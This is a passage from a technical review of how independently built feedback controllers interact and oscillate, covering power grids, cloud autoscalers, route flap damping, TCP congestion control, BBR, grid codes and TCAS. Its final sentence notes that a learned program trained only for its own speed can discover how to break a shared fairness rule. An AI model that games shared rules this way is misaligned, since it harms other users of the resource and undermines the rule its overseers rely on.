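*OperAItor* (2026), a system that uses language models to run a simulated chemical plant, has a similar limitation. Its statistical monitor confirmed a pump failure, a loss of cooling and a biased sensor within two minutes, and a slowly failing valve after 8.5 minutes, but each of these faults was in a single piece of equipment.

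The 2,016 simulated runs by Territo and colleagues suggest that predicting oscillations from a plant's design is an unreliable substitute for tracing their causes, even when engineers have a model of the plant. The damping ratio, the standard calculated measure, had a median of 0.036 in the 82 runs that ended in limit cycles and 0.166 in the runs that settled, but the ranges overlapped widely. A threshold high enough to flag all 82 would also have flagged 1,803 of the other 1,934 runs. One reason is that the speed of the temperature controller's integral action had a large effect on whether the plant settled but little effect on the damping ratio.

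A program trained on the design settings found 14 of the 82 limit cycles in combinations of plant and upset absent from its training data, while the program trained on the plant's early behaviour found 60. These programs predict whether a plant will oscillate but do not identify the loops responsible.

### Following the energy on a power grid

Grid engineers can use physics to trace an oscillation. The dissipating energy flow method calculates whether a device is feeding energy into a swing or draining it:

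W = ∫ (P dθ + (Q ÷ V) dV)

P and Q are the active and reactive power that the device delivers, V is the voltage at its terminals and θ is the voltage's phase angle, all filtered to leave only the oscillating part. If W rises over time, the device is a source of the oscillation, and if W falls, it is a sink. The P term increases W when the device delivers extra power while θ is rising, which is when the local frequency is above normal. This strengthens the oscillation, like pushing a swing in the direction it is moving. A generator that cuts its power when the frequency is high damps the oscillation.

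The same calculation works for a power line. *Location Method for Forced Oscillation Sources Caused by Synchronous Generators* (2021) explains that the sign of the result shows which side of the line the source is on, so an engineer can trace the energy back from line to line.

The method needs only the voltage and current measured where a device connects to the grid. Thornhill and Horch note that the transmission company owns these measurements, while generating companies own the data on their generators' speed. An operator can therefore run the calculation without access to any device maker's control program.

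A forced oscillation is easiest to trace when it has a single source, like the one before the Iberian blackout, which the expert panel traced to a converter. Interactions often have several sources. In *Identification of Sub/Super-Synchronous Control Interaction Paths Using Dissipative Energy Flow*, Chatterjee, Nekkalapu and colleagues (2025) simulated a wind farm and a conventional generator on a network that included a line with series capacitors, the arrangement behind the 2009 Texas event. At 25 Hz, both the wind farm and the generator fed energy into the oscillation, and the line with the capacitors absorbed most of it. The researchers then mistuned one of the wind farm's controllers, which added an oscillation at 105 Hz. The wind farm was the only source of this second oscillation, and the generator was a sink.

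An operator therefore has to do the calculation separately for each frequency. With two sources at 25 Hz, the method correctly shows that the oscillation has no single source, but not which device to retune. These results come from simulation. The theory is also best established for conventional generators, although *Extending the Dissipating Energy Flow Method to Flexible AC Transmission Systems* (Chatterjee, Samanta and Chaudhuri, 2021) works out when two kinds of power-electronic equipment can act as sources.

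### Probing for a hidden loop

A firm can test what reacts to a quantity by deliberately pushing it, because routine data show only what changes together. In the one-line model, suppose a firm's controller removes half of any deviation each round (k = 0.5). The firm pushes the quantity 10 units above its goal and expects it to be 5 above one round later. If it is 2 below instead, the total k is 1.2, so something else is correcting the same deviation with a k of 0.7. The total is also only 0.8 below the shared loop's limit of 2. The firm cannot see the other controller, and the quantity might partly return to normal without one, so the firm needs an estimate of that natural return to be sure another controller is involved.

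A push of 10 units may be unacceptable in a working system, but small random pushes can give the same answer if the firm averages over enough rounds. When the ordinary noise is ten times as large as the pushes, measuring the response to within about 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds. An autoscaler that acts every 15 seconds needs 42 hours for this, and the hidden controller must behave the same way throughout.

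Process engineers also look for the cause by changing a controller's settings. If a valve sticks, changing the controller's gain changes the size and period of the swing, and Thornhill and Horch advise trying half the gain first. If two linear loops are interacting, lowering one gain can stop the swing. In the one-line model, two controllers with k = 1.2 produce growing swings, but lowering one to 0.6 reduces the total to 1.8 and the swing dies out. A swing that disappears when the gain falls therefore suggests overcorrection, while one that continues at a different size suggests a sticking valve.

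### Where nobody sees all the loops

A chemical plant has one owner, who can put every measurement on one screen. In a cloud, the measurements are split between the customer, who sees response times, and the provider, who sees processor speeds. During the 2025 AWS outage, customers whose connections failed could not see that health checks were alternating between pass and fail.

Justia's *Reactive loop sensing in multi-datacenter deployments*, a 2013 patent application, proposes a remedy for the pair that Ford described, a load balancer and a power manager run by different companies. A program would collect measurements from both companies and fit a model to estimate how strongly each system affects the other, which nobody can measure directly. It would then apply standard stability tests to the model and warn the owners before the swings grew. Other automated systems could also query it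 to check whether their loops conflicted with those already running. The application gives no test results, and the scheme depends on rival companies sharing measurements that they usually prefer to keep private.

Even shared measurements can miss a fast swing. Ford's two controllers move the load back and forth every minute, so a full cycle takes two minutes and five-minute averages would smooth out most of the swing. If the controllers' clocks drift, the swings also appear and disappear, so a program would have to search the record piece by piece, since a test over a whole day assumes that the swing is always present.

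In markets, how much an outsider can find out depends on which data are public. Eisen worked out the fly-book pricing rules from listed prices alone, and Garcia Seuma measured a liquidation loop using only Hyperliquid's public trade records. Kirilenko and colleagues needed confidential records to study the Flash Crash, and even those did not contain the programs' rules.

Supply chains can oscillate too, when each firm's reordering rule amplifies small changes in its customers' orders. Thornhill and Horch expect the methods from chemical plants to carry over, but firms often keep only weekly averages, or 52 values a year. At that rate, it would take 38 years to collect the 2,000 samples that transfer entropy needs.

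## Methods of damping, and how they can backfire

Engineers who know which loops are interacting can rarely redesign all of them, because some belong to other firms. They usually damp the controllers they own by making them respond less strongly, less often or at different times, or by limiting what the controllers may do. Each method prevents one kind of failure but can cause another.

### Lower gain

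Lowering the gain is the most direct remedy for overcorrection. It helps against both delay and extra neighbours, since both reduce the same stability margin. But it also slows correction. If twenty controllers share a quantity and each uses k = 0.05, their total gain is a safe 1, and together they remove a deviation in one round. If nineteen drop out, the last one removes only 5% a round and takes about 14 rounds to halve the deviation.

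Some loops stay badly damped at any gain. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Based Decentralized Stability Criterion and Active-Damping Design for DC Microgrids*, studied power converters that connect batteries and solar panels to small direct-current grids. Each converter has a slow voltage loop around a fast current loop. In simplified models that treat the current loop as instant, some converters absorb energy from oscillations at every frequency. When the researchers included the current loop's limited speed, some of the same converters fed energy into oscillations whatever their gain settings. Their remedy adds a loop that responds to the current in the converter's output capacitor and leaves the existing controls in place.

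### Slowing down when results differ from the forecast

Choosing a safe gain in advance requires information about neighbouring controllers. Pervaiz, Das and colleagues (2026), in *WASL*, propose that each controller instead lower its own gain at runtime whenever its results differ too much from its predictions.

In their first experiment, Pervaiz and colleagues ran Xapian, a search engine, on a single server with two controllers. The application's controller chose how many processor cores to use, and the machine's controller set the processor's clock frequencies. Both had to keep the tail latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) below a limit, one with as few cores as possible and the other with as little power as possible. Each managed this alone. When they ran together, both cut resources while responses were fast, which pushed latency over the limit. Both then added resources,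 and the cycle repeated. Tail latency was 35% higher than with one controller. In one cycle, the application's controller cut the cores from 8 to 2. The researchers found that a cut to 4, with similarly moderate changes elsewhere, could have kept latency under the limit.

Their method, WASL, does the following at each control step:

1. It divides the measured and the expected latency by a reference latency, taken from a configuration known to work well or estimated from earlier readings.
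2. It subtracts the expected ratio from the measured one to get the deviation.
3. It combines this deviation with the previous two into an estimate.
4. If the estimate exceeds a threshold γ, it multiplies the setting that governs the controller's speed by γ ÷ estimate. Otherwise it keeps the previous multiplier.

Suppose the reference is 10 milliseconds, the expected latency is 12 and the measured latency is 14. Their ratios to the reference are 1.2 and 1.4, so the deviation is 0.2. If the estimate is also 0.2 and γ is 0.05, the controller adapts at a quarter of its normal speed. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so WASL can only slow a controller down. The controllers exchange no messages.

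Pervaiz and colleagues tested WASL with five applications: Xapian, a translation system, a key-value store, a transaction database and a handwriting recogniser. They used an adaptive controller that learns, a conventional proportional-integral (PI) feedback controller and a reinforcement learning controller. They compared WASL against uncoordinated controllers and against a single central controller that set everything.

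With one application on the server, tail latency without coordination was roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the central controller. WASL nearly matched the central controller but did slightly worse for the translation system with two of the controller types.

The paper reports that WASL reduces tail latency by up to 84%, which is the average for the PI controllers. This doesn't fit the other figures. If latency without coordination is 1.8 times that of the central controller, and WASL only matches the central controller, then WASL cuts latency by about 44%. The 84% probably means that latency without coordination was 84% higher than with WASL, which would be a cut of about 46%.

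In tests with pairs of applications, latency without coordination was typically 1.4 to 3.6 times as high as with WASL, and over 29 times as high for one pair with PI controllers. When the two applications and the machine each used a different type of controller, as is likely in a real cloud, the reported improvement from WASL was only about 1.3-fold. Pervaiz and colleagues did not test the central controller on pairs, because a cloud provider cannot know in advance which applications will share a machine. All the tests ran on one server.

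WASL has several limits. Every controller on the machine needs to use it, since a controller that keeps adapting quickly can push the others into larger changes. It doesn't work for controllers that take fixed steps or only switch something on and off. Engineers have to find γ by trial for each application, and it was between 0.05 and 0.08 in these tests. A sudden rise in demand also makes latency differ from the forecast, so WASL may slow a controller just when it needs to add capacity.

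### Sharing signals between controllers

Controllers can also coordinate by exchanging information. *Control Systems for Computing Systems* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure in an IBM computer that shows why this might help. The hardware slowed underused processor cores, which saved power and kept each core busier. The operating system's scheduler was meant to pack work onto fewer cores when cores were underused, and to switch on more when they were busy. But the hardware slowed the cores before the scheduler could pack the work. The scheduler then detected busy cores and switched on more, which left each one underused again, so the hardware slowed them further. Eventually every core was on at its lowest speed, which wasted energy and hurt performance.

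One design, a later version of Yukta, gives the hardware and the operating system separate controllers that read some of each other's signals. The designers of each controller treat the rest of the other layer's behaviour as an uncertainty. They set a bound on how wrong their model may be, then use a standard method to find a controller that works for every case within that bound. The companies involved must agree on which signals to share, but they can keep their control rules secret.

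Pervaiz and colleagues compare several such designs with their own.

| Design | What the controllers share | Work needed to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| SOSA, with a central supervisor | Decisions and sensor readings | Rewrite the supervisor |
| Yukta, without a central controller | System and application settings | Rewrite the controllers of the layers |
| CoADAPT, without a central controller | Constraints, decisions and shared variables | Rewrite how each system plans its changes |
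| WASL | Nothing | Add one call to each controller |

The WASL paper does not test WASL against designs that share signals without a central controller. It argues that none could beat the paper's central controller, which also had shared information. The comparison is therefore better evidence for WASL's convenience than for its performance.

### Hysteresis

Hysteresis means using different thresholds for switching on and switching off, so that small changes cause no action. Suppose an autoscaler adds a server when the average load exceeds 70% and removes one when it falls below 40%. If one server is at 72%, the scaler adds a second and the average falls to 36%. That is below 40%, so the scaler removes a server, the load returns to 72%, and the cycle repeats. If two servers are at 72%, adding a third lowers the average to 48%, which is between the thresholds, so the scaler keeps all three.

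In general, adding one server to n servers changes the load from u to u × n ÷ (n + 1). The largest fall below the lower threshold occurs when u is only just above the upper one. If the upper threshold is H and the lower one L, the scaler avoids flapping only if

H − L ≥ H ÷ (n + 1).

The right-hand side is how far the load drops when the scaler adds one server, so the gap between the thresholds must be at least that large.

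| Servers before the step | Load after adding one at 70% | Narrowest safe band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35 points |
| 2 | 47% | 23 points |
| 3 | 53% | 18 points |
| 10 | 64% | 6 points |

The band in the example is 30 points wide, so flapping occurs only when a single server is running, at loads between 70% and 80%. A test with three servers would not reveal the problem. Larger steps need a wider band. Adding two servers at once to a pair at 70% lowers the load to 35%, so the band must be 35 points wide instead of the 23 needed when adding one.

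The rule also assumes that no other controller reacts. If two servers are running at 71% load, adding a third lowers the load to 47%, which is too high to trigger a removal. But if a power manager speeds up the processors by 20% at the same time, the measured load falls to 39%, and the scaler removes a server.

Some autoscalers predict the result of a step before taking it, instead of relying on a wide band. In the example in Microsoft's *What is "Flapping" in App Service autoscale?*, the scaler adds a server at 80% load. With three servers at 60%, removing one would put the other two at 90%, so the scaler keeps all three. At 50%, the other two would be at 75%, so it removes one. Microsoft's *Flapping in Autoscale* warns that a scaler can look broken when it skips a step, because the load has passed the threshold and nothing happens. The prediction assumes that processor speed stays constant,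 so a power manager that changes the speed can make it wrong.

Hysteresis also leaves lasting errors. Three servers at 41% utilization keep running indefinitely, although two could carry the same work at 62%. The number of servers then depends on both current demand and whether demand has been rising or falling. The autoscaler whose effects Casamayor Pujol and colleagues could not predict from ordinary records worked this way.

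### Cooldown periods and rate limits

A cooldown makes a controller wait a fixed time after each change before making another, so that it can measure the effect. This helps when readings are delayed. For example, a single controller with k = 1.2 and readings one round old produces growing swings. If it waits one round after each change, every reading reflects its last correction, and each change reduces the deviation to a fifth of its size. Cooldowns do not help two controllers that each have k = 1.2, wait equally long and then act together, because each joint correction still multiplies the deviation by −1.4.

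A rate limit caps how much a controller can change a quantity in a given time. If the two controllers could each move the quantity by 1 unit a round instead of 10, it would still swing forever, but by 2 units instead of 20. However, bringing it back from 51 units off its goal would take about 25 rounds instead of 3.

Kubernetes' *KEP-853*, a design proposal for the autoscaler, includes a setting that adds at most one copy of an application every five minutes. With that setting, an application that suddenly needed ten copies instead of one would wait about 40 minutes. Kubernetes' default settings avoid this by delaying only removals. This suits websites, where too few servers do more harm than too many, but for some controllers a delay in either direction can be harmful.

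### Route flap damping

The internet's routers use a cooldown that gets longer the more often a route has changed. The internet is made up of more than 70,000 separately run networks, whose routers announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach and by what route. In the early 1990s, a single faulty line could mean that a route kept appearing and disappearing, and every router that held the full routing table had to process each change. According to RIPE, a European forum of network operators, this overloaded some routers and made them crash repeatedly.

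Villamizar (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, explains why a fixed timer was unsatisfactory. It slows down every change, including changes to routes with no history of trouble. The alternative, route flap damping, keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. Under Cisco's default settings, a withdrawal of the route adds 1,000 points and a change in its details adds 500. The score halves every 15 minutes. When it exceeds 2,000, the router stops using the route until the score falls below 750, but for no more than an hour. From a score of p, this takes

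15 × log₂(p ÷ 750) minutes,

or 21 minutes from 2,000 and 30 minutes from 3,000.

For a single router with a faulty neighbour, the rule is sensible. Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* how it fails in a network. In their example, five routers all connect to one another, and router 1 withdraws its route to a destination. The other four don't yet know that the destination is unreachable, so each tries routes through the others. In about a minute, router 5 sends a customer's router three dead replacement routes and then a withdrawal. These messages add 3 × 500 + 1,000 = 2,500 points, enough for the customer's router to suppress the route. If router 1's route then returns and stays up, the customer's router can ignore it for up to 26 minutes. With the settings that operators then recommended, a route that had failed only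 once could be out of use for an hour.

When neighbouring routers searched for another path, route flap damping counted the search as evidence that the route was unstable. Sites with many connections could suffer most, because more paths often produce more messages. Tests on real Cisco and Juniper routers confirmed the effect. One proposed fix was for damping to ignore a steady progression from better to worse routes, which such a search typically produces.

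The dampers also interact with one another. When one router's waiting time ends, it announces the route again, and its neighbour counts the announcement as another change and may raise its own penalty. *Timer Interaction in Route Flap Damping*, by Zhang, Pei and colleagues, calls this secondary charging. In one of the paper's simulations, a route failed once, and a router seven steps away should have accepted it again after about 2,000 seconds. It took more than 5,000 seconds because its neighbours' announcements kept raising its penalty. Damping worked as intended only when a route kept flapping, because the router next to the fault then suppressed the route for longer than all the others. Zhang and colleagues proposed that each message identify the original fault, so that routers would not penalise its after-effects.

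RIPE published recommended settings for route flap damping in 2001, but in 2006 it advised operators to switch damping off because it did more harm than good. Later measurements suggested a compromise, which was to keep damping but raise its threshold. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) reports that 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages at one router during a week. A higher threshold would suppress mainly those blocks.

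| Penalty that triggers suppression | Address blocks suppressed during the week | Reduction in messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

RIPE adopted a minimum of 6,000 in 2013. Pelsser and colleagues recommended the same minimum, or 12,000 for cautious operators, and suggested a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing anything. They also advised manufacturers not to change their defaults because some operators relied on them, but this left the harmful settings in place for anyone who never changed them. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (2020), Gray, Mosig and colleagues deliberately flapped test routes and found that at least 9% of the networks they measured still used damping, mostly with the old defaults.

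Pelsser and colleagues note that an attacker can also exploit damping by faking flapping, which makes other networks suppress a victim's routes. A higher suppression threshold makes this slightly harder.

### Random timing

Ford's load balancer and power manager destabilise each other only when they act within about 10 seconds of each other, so varying their timing at random should help. Suppose n controllers share a quantity, each with the same k, and each acts in a given round with probability 1/n. Each round then multiplies the average squared deviation by

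1 − 2k + k²(2 − 1/n),

which is below 1 only if k is below 2 ÷ (2 − 1/n). For two controllers the limit is 1.33, so a pair with k = 1.2 now settles. For twenty it is about 1.03, compared with 0.1 if all of them act every round.

With k = 1.2, twenty controllers still fail. In about three quarters of rounds, at most one acts, and the deviation shrinks or stays the same. In about one round in 13, three or more act together, and the deviation grows to at least 2.6 times its size. Random timing can therefore turn a steady oscillation into rare, sudden jumps, which a short test is likely to miss. Each controller also needs to know roughly how many others there are to choose how often to act.

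### Caps, pauses and manual control

A hard cap limits how far a runaway can go, even if nobody knows which loop is at fault. But it can also block changes that are needed. An autoscaler at its maximum cannot add capacity during a real surge in demand, and Microsoft's *Autoscale best practices* notes that no scaling can occur if the minimum and maximum are equal. AWS's planned limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove will probably have a similar drawback, since it could keep some failed machines in service.

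Pauses can backfire if only some participants take them, as when individual firms stopped buying during the 2010 Flash Crash.

Switching a controller to manual breaks its loop completely, and AWS's engineers ended their extra connection errors this way. Kubernetes lets users disable only the automatic removal of copies. This stops flapping, but each brief surge can then add copies that stay until somebody removes them, so the number can climb to the maximum. Switching off a controller can also destabilise a neighbour whose settings depend on it, like the heater controller tuned while the one next to it was running.

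People also react more slowly than most of these loops, and their corrections can cause other problems. In April 2025, Spanish grid operators damped oscillations, but their actions also raised the voltage.

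## Shared rules for controllers built by different parties

Some damping methods, such as WASL, work only if the neighbouring controllers use them too. Owners who keep their programs secret therefore need a shared rule. A tester must be able to check that a device follows the rule by testing that device alone, without reading its program. The rule must also keep protecting the system when unknown controllers join, and owners must have a reason to obey it.

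Since the late 1980s, the internet has used a common rule for its congestion control programs, which come from many firms and share the same links.

### Add slowly, halve on congestion

A sender cannot observe a link's capacity or how many other senders are using it. In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) worked out how senders could still reach equal shares of the link if the only feedback they received was whether it was overloaded.

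Suppose senders A and B share a link that carries 100 units a round. A starts at 70 and B at 10, and each adds 1 unit every round. When the total reaches 100, the link signals an overload and both halve their rates.

| Overload | A before halving | B before halving | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Second | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Third | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 |

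The gap between the two senders' rates stays the same while both add, and halves whenever both halve their rates. Chiu and Jain plotted this with A's rate on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, so equal shares lie on the diagonal. Adding moves the point parallel to the diagonal, and halving moves it straight towards the origin, which brings it closer to the diagonal.

Other rules fail this test. If both senders add and subtract fixed amounts, the gap between their rates never changes. If both multiply in each direction, the ratio of their rates never changes. Chiu and Jain considered rules in which a sender multiplies its rate by one constant and adds another. They proved that the decrease has to be a pure multiplication and the increase has to include a fixed addition. Engineers call this additive increase, multiplicative decrease.

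Multiplicative decrease also solves the problem of gains that add up. When twenty senders each halve their own rates, the total rate only halves, whereas twenty controllers that each remove half of a shared deviation together remove ten times as much as they should. The senders' increases do add up, so twenty senders overshoot the link's capacity by more than two do.

The total keeps swinging between 50 and 100. The designers accepted this limit cycle because senders cannot learn from a one-bit signal how far they are from the goal. Chiu and Jain also assumed that all senders receive the signal and react at the same moment, and left the effect of delay as an open question.

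A gentler cut makes the swings smaller. *A Delay Based Approach for Congestion Avoidance in Interconnected Heterogeneous Computer Networks* recommends multiplying the rate by 0.875. The total then stays between 87.5 and 100, but the gap between the senders takes about 32 rounds to halve instead of 25. Either cut leads to equal shares if both senders use it. But if A halves its rate and B cuts its rate by only an eighth, they end up at 20 and 80 at each overload, and B sends five times as much as A on average. Both programs meet Chiu and Jain's conditions, so those conditions don't ensure a fair outcome unless the senders also agree on how strongly to react.

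### What a new algorithm owes the old ones

The oldest widely used version of this rule is Reno, which adds one packet per round trip and halves its rate when a packet goes missing. If Reno peaks at W packets per round trip, it needs W/2 round trips to climb back after halving, and it sends ¾W per trip on average. It therefore loses one packet in every ⅜W², which gives

average rate ≈ 1.22 ÷ √(loss rate) packets per round trip.

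At a loss rate of 1%, the formula for TCP Reno's sending rate gives about 12 packets per round trip. Engineers turned this formula into an expectation, known as TCP-friendliness, that a new algorithm should send at about the rate Reno would at the same loss rate. A tester needs to measure only losses and speed, so the algorithm's code can stay secret.

Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2025) argue in *Contracts* that every fair algorithm contains an agreement of this kind, even if its designers did not intend one. A sender cannot tell whether it is competing with three ordinary senders or with one that sends three times as much, although its fair share differs between the two cases. All senders must therefore convert a signal they can all observe, such as loss or delay, into a rate in the same way.

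The formula that converts a congestion signal into a sending rate involves a trade-off between tolerating measurement error and keeping the signal within a narrow range. If a sender using Reno's formula overestimates the loss rate by 10%, it slows by about 5%. Under a steeper rule, with the rate proportional to 1/delay², overestimating the delay by 10% slows it by 17%. But to cover links whose speeds differ a hundredfold, the loss rate under Reno has to vary by a factor of 10,000, while the delay under the steeper rule has to vary by a factor of only 10.

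Agarwal and colleagues' method also works on learned programs. They run the program on many different links, record where it settles and fit a curve. When they did this for Astraea, the learned program whose developers rewarded fairness, they found that the curve's extreme shape makes the program vulnerable to small random delays and can starve some connections. The method describes how a program behaves alongside copies of itself, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest extending it to mixtures of programs.

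Strict friendliness to Reno would have limited the internet's use of fast long-distance links. A 10-gigabit-per-second link with a round trip of 0.1 seconds holds about 83,000 packets in transit. After halving its sending window once, Reno needs nearly 42,000 round trips, or about 70 minutes, to fill the link again.

### The 2025 guidance

In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, replaced its 2007 guidance on new congestion control algorithms. The replacement, Duke and Fairhurst's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, asks whether a new algorithm could harm other traffic more than the standardised ones do, through added delay, lost packets or unequal shares of bandwidth. Reviewers must consider whether it could starve other traffic of bandwidth and whether it slows down when feedback stops. A new algorithm no longer has to be friendly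 to Reno or to CUBIC, Reno's successor as the Linux default.

Most of the guidance consists of criteria with no fixed pass mark, which reviewers weigh case by case. Its firmest provisions require each specification to state whether the IETF considers the algorithm safe for the internet and where people should not use it. They also say that experimental algorithms should not be a default, and that operators should use them only where they are measuring the results and can switch the algorithm off.

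The IETF cannot stop anyone from using an algorithm, as Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge with two examples. CUBIC appeared in a research paper in 2008, and a significant fraction of connections used it before anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015. It became a proposed standard only in 2023. Google's BBR also spread widely without IETF approval.

### The dispute over BBR

BBR first appeared in 2016. Reno and CUBIC speed up until a router's buffer overflows, which delays everything else in the queue, including video calls. BBR instead estimates the link's capacity and shortest round-trip time, and is designed to send just enough to fill the link. The delay was a real problem, but the first version of BBR could take far more than an equal share of the link's capacity.

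Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, tested a formula by Ware and colleagues that explains why. The first version of BBR gets about

½ + 1/(2X) + 4N/q

of the link, where N is the number of BBR connections, q is the buffer size in packets and X is the buffer size as a multiple of the data that the link holds in transit. The number of competing connections does not appear in the formula. On a link of 50 megabits a second with a 30-millisecond round trip and X = 4, one BBR connection gets about 63%. If 16 older connections share the rest, each gets 2.3%, about a 28th of BBR's share. In tests against a single older connection, the formula's typical error was about 7 percentage points.

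Duke and Fairhurst add that this version failed the IETF's criterion on packet loss, because several BBR connections sharing a small buffer lost packets continually. Google revised it, and the second version took less than its fair share when competing with CUBIC. In Sarpkaya and colleagues' tests, the third version, from 2023, got close to its fair share when buffers were small and less than its fair share when they were large.

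They cite another study in which the third version of BBR dominated CUBIC with a small buffer, but that study used a round trip of 100 milliseconds, compared with 30 to 40 in their own tests. They think CUBIC recovers from losses more slowly on longer paths, which lets BBR dominate. Whether BBR is fair therefore depends on the path, so a single test cannot settle the dispute.

*TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025) reports another problem on wireless links. The throughput of BBR's third version and CUBIC swung in opposite directions, with one rising towards 7.5 megabits a second while the other fell to 2 or 3. Whenever BBR slowed down, CUBIC took the capacity.

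Better routers can partly replace the rule. Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel (2025), in *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks*, found that BBR shared bandwidth much more fairly when the router managed its queues, especially with FQ-CoDel. This method gives each connection its own queue and serves the queues in turn, so an aggressive sender mostly delays its own packets. The protection works even if the sender doesn't cooperate, but the owner of the congested router has to install it.

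### Grid codes

A grid code lists the conditions that equipment must meet to connect to an electricity grid. The grid operator can refuse to connect a device, a power the IETF lacks. Some codes already include local certificates. Huang and colleagues list three sets of requirements for grid-forming converters:

| Body | Requirement |
|---|---|
| NERC, North America | Passive from 0 to 300 Hz |
| UNIFI, a US consortium | Passive from about 4 to 40 Hz, with low gain from 10 to 40 Hz |
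| Fingrid, Finland's grid operator | Positive resistance from 0 to 47 Hz and from 53 to 250 Hz |

The stability proofs assume a condition that holds at every frequency, so meeting it over a limited range does not fully guarantee stability. UNIFI's range would include swings like the 2009 Texas event but not the slow oscillations that preceded the Iberian blackout. Fingrid leaves out a band around the grid's 50 Hz, probably because a converter has to regulate its power at those frequencies.

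Other rules set out what a device should deliver but not how fast. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found this gap in Spain. A conventional generator had to match its target for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and missing the target had no economic consequence. The final cascade, from the first large trip to the loss of the lines to other countries, took 24 seconds, so a generator could have missed its target throughout and still met the 75% rule.

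Operators also could not monitor in real time the difference between the reactive power they needed and what generators supplied, according to pv magazine. Digital Substation reports that the grid had too few precise measuring devices to reconstruct the oscillations fully afterwards. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, sees the generators' failure as a symptom of rules that had not kept up with how the grid operated. Spain's grid operator has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage, according to a presentation published by EPRG (2026), Cambridge University's energy policy group.

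New codes also exempt old equipment. Texas requires batteries with connection agreements signed since 1 April 2026 to pass tests of the whole plant's model and of individual units. Nexithon Technologies' *Grid-Forming Is Now a Spec* (2026) reports that about 50 gigawatts of older projects are exempt. The grid operator has proposed paying owners $1,500 per megawatt to upgrade, up to $25 million in total, enough for about 17 gigawatts. In October 2026 Portugal made grid-forming control compulsory for new battery plants that connect to the transmission grid or have at least 45 megawatts of capacity, according to ESS News' *Portugal makes grid-forming mandatory for large battery storage plants* (2026).

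Germany pays owners for inertia, which suitable inverters can imitate, and this gives them a reason to comply. Its inertia market admits certified equipment. *SMA battery inverter first to win grid-forming certification for German inertia market* (Colthorpe, 2026) reports the first such certificate for an inverter maker.

### Trading programs

European Union rules from 2017 require firms to test trading programs outside the live market before using them. Firms must also run yearly stress tests at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Each firm needs a kill switch that can cancel all its waiting orders at once, and automatic limits on the price and size of its orders.

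These duties don't require a firm to reveal its program to competitors, and regulators can fine a firm that ignores its duties. But a firm's test environment doesn't contain its rivals' current programs, so a test can show that a program copes with heavy traffic but not how the rivals' programs will respond to it. The selling program in the 2010 Flash Crash followed its owner's instructions, so it might well have passed such a test.

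A kill switch removes only one firm's orders. If many firms use theirs at once, buyers disappear, as in 2010, so markets also need price bands and halts that apply to every firm.

### Aircraft that agree on who climbs

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. About 15 to 35 seconds before a possible collision, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft climbed, they could still collide, so the two units coordinate. The first unit to select a direction sends the other a message ruling out that direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number reverses its selection.

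The number breaks the tie because it is different for every aircraft, even though it is unrelated to flying. Distinct numbers helped some groups of language-model agents in the same way.

TCAS coordination works only if pilots follow its instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they did. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

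TCAS standardises the device's internal workings much more than the other regimes do, because manufacturers build their units to the same published decision logic. A shared logic would be hard to impose on competitors whose programs are their product. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, takes its decisions from a computer-optimised table but keeps the coordination messages so that it can work with older units. Aircraft without either system cannot take part in the coordination.

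### Rules for learned controllers and AI agents

Most existing standards for AI agents don't address how strongly agents may react to one another. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, defines how agents describe themselves and exchange messages. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, focused on security, identity and interoperability. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with people or other systems, but it doesn't limit their gain or require tests with other firms' systems.

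Such a rule could draw on the internet's experience. Duke and Fairhurst expect a sender to stop under severe congestion, or to slow to one packet per round trip and then wait exponentially longer between packets. An agent that calls a shared service could follow the same rule, and a tester could check this without access to the agent's underlying model by making the service fail and timing the agent's retries.

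A tester could also check a pricing bot simply by raising a rival's price and recording how far the bot follows. Under the product rule, prices cannot spiral upward if no bot charges more than its rival, but this limit would forbid ordinary markups. A price ceiling would prevent most of the harm at a lower cost to sellers.

A controller is harder to test when its response varies with conditions. Sage responded differently outside its training range, and the language-model agents responded differently when only the layout of their reports changed. A certificate would cover only the conditions tested, and a new version of the model would need a new test.

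It is also unclear who would do the testing. Ford suggested a trusted third party to deal with hidden dependencies between cloud companies, similar to Underwriters Laboratories, the US firm that certifies electrical goods. Such a body could also run two companies' controllers together without showing either company the other's program. This would narrow what Reid and colleagues call the joint evaluation gap, but only for the combinations tested. The owner of the shared resource could also do the testing, because a grid operator, an exchange or a cloud company can refuse access to anyone who fails.

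Without such a gatekeeper, a controller can gain by breaking the rule. In the two-sender example, B gets five times as much traffic as A by cutting its rate less. If A copies B, the shares become equal again, but overloads happen about every 6 rounds instead of every 25. A program trained only to maximise its own speed can discover the smaller cut even if no one decides to break the rule.

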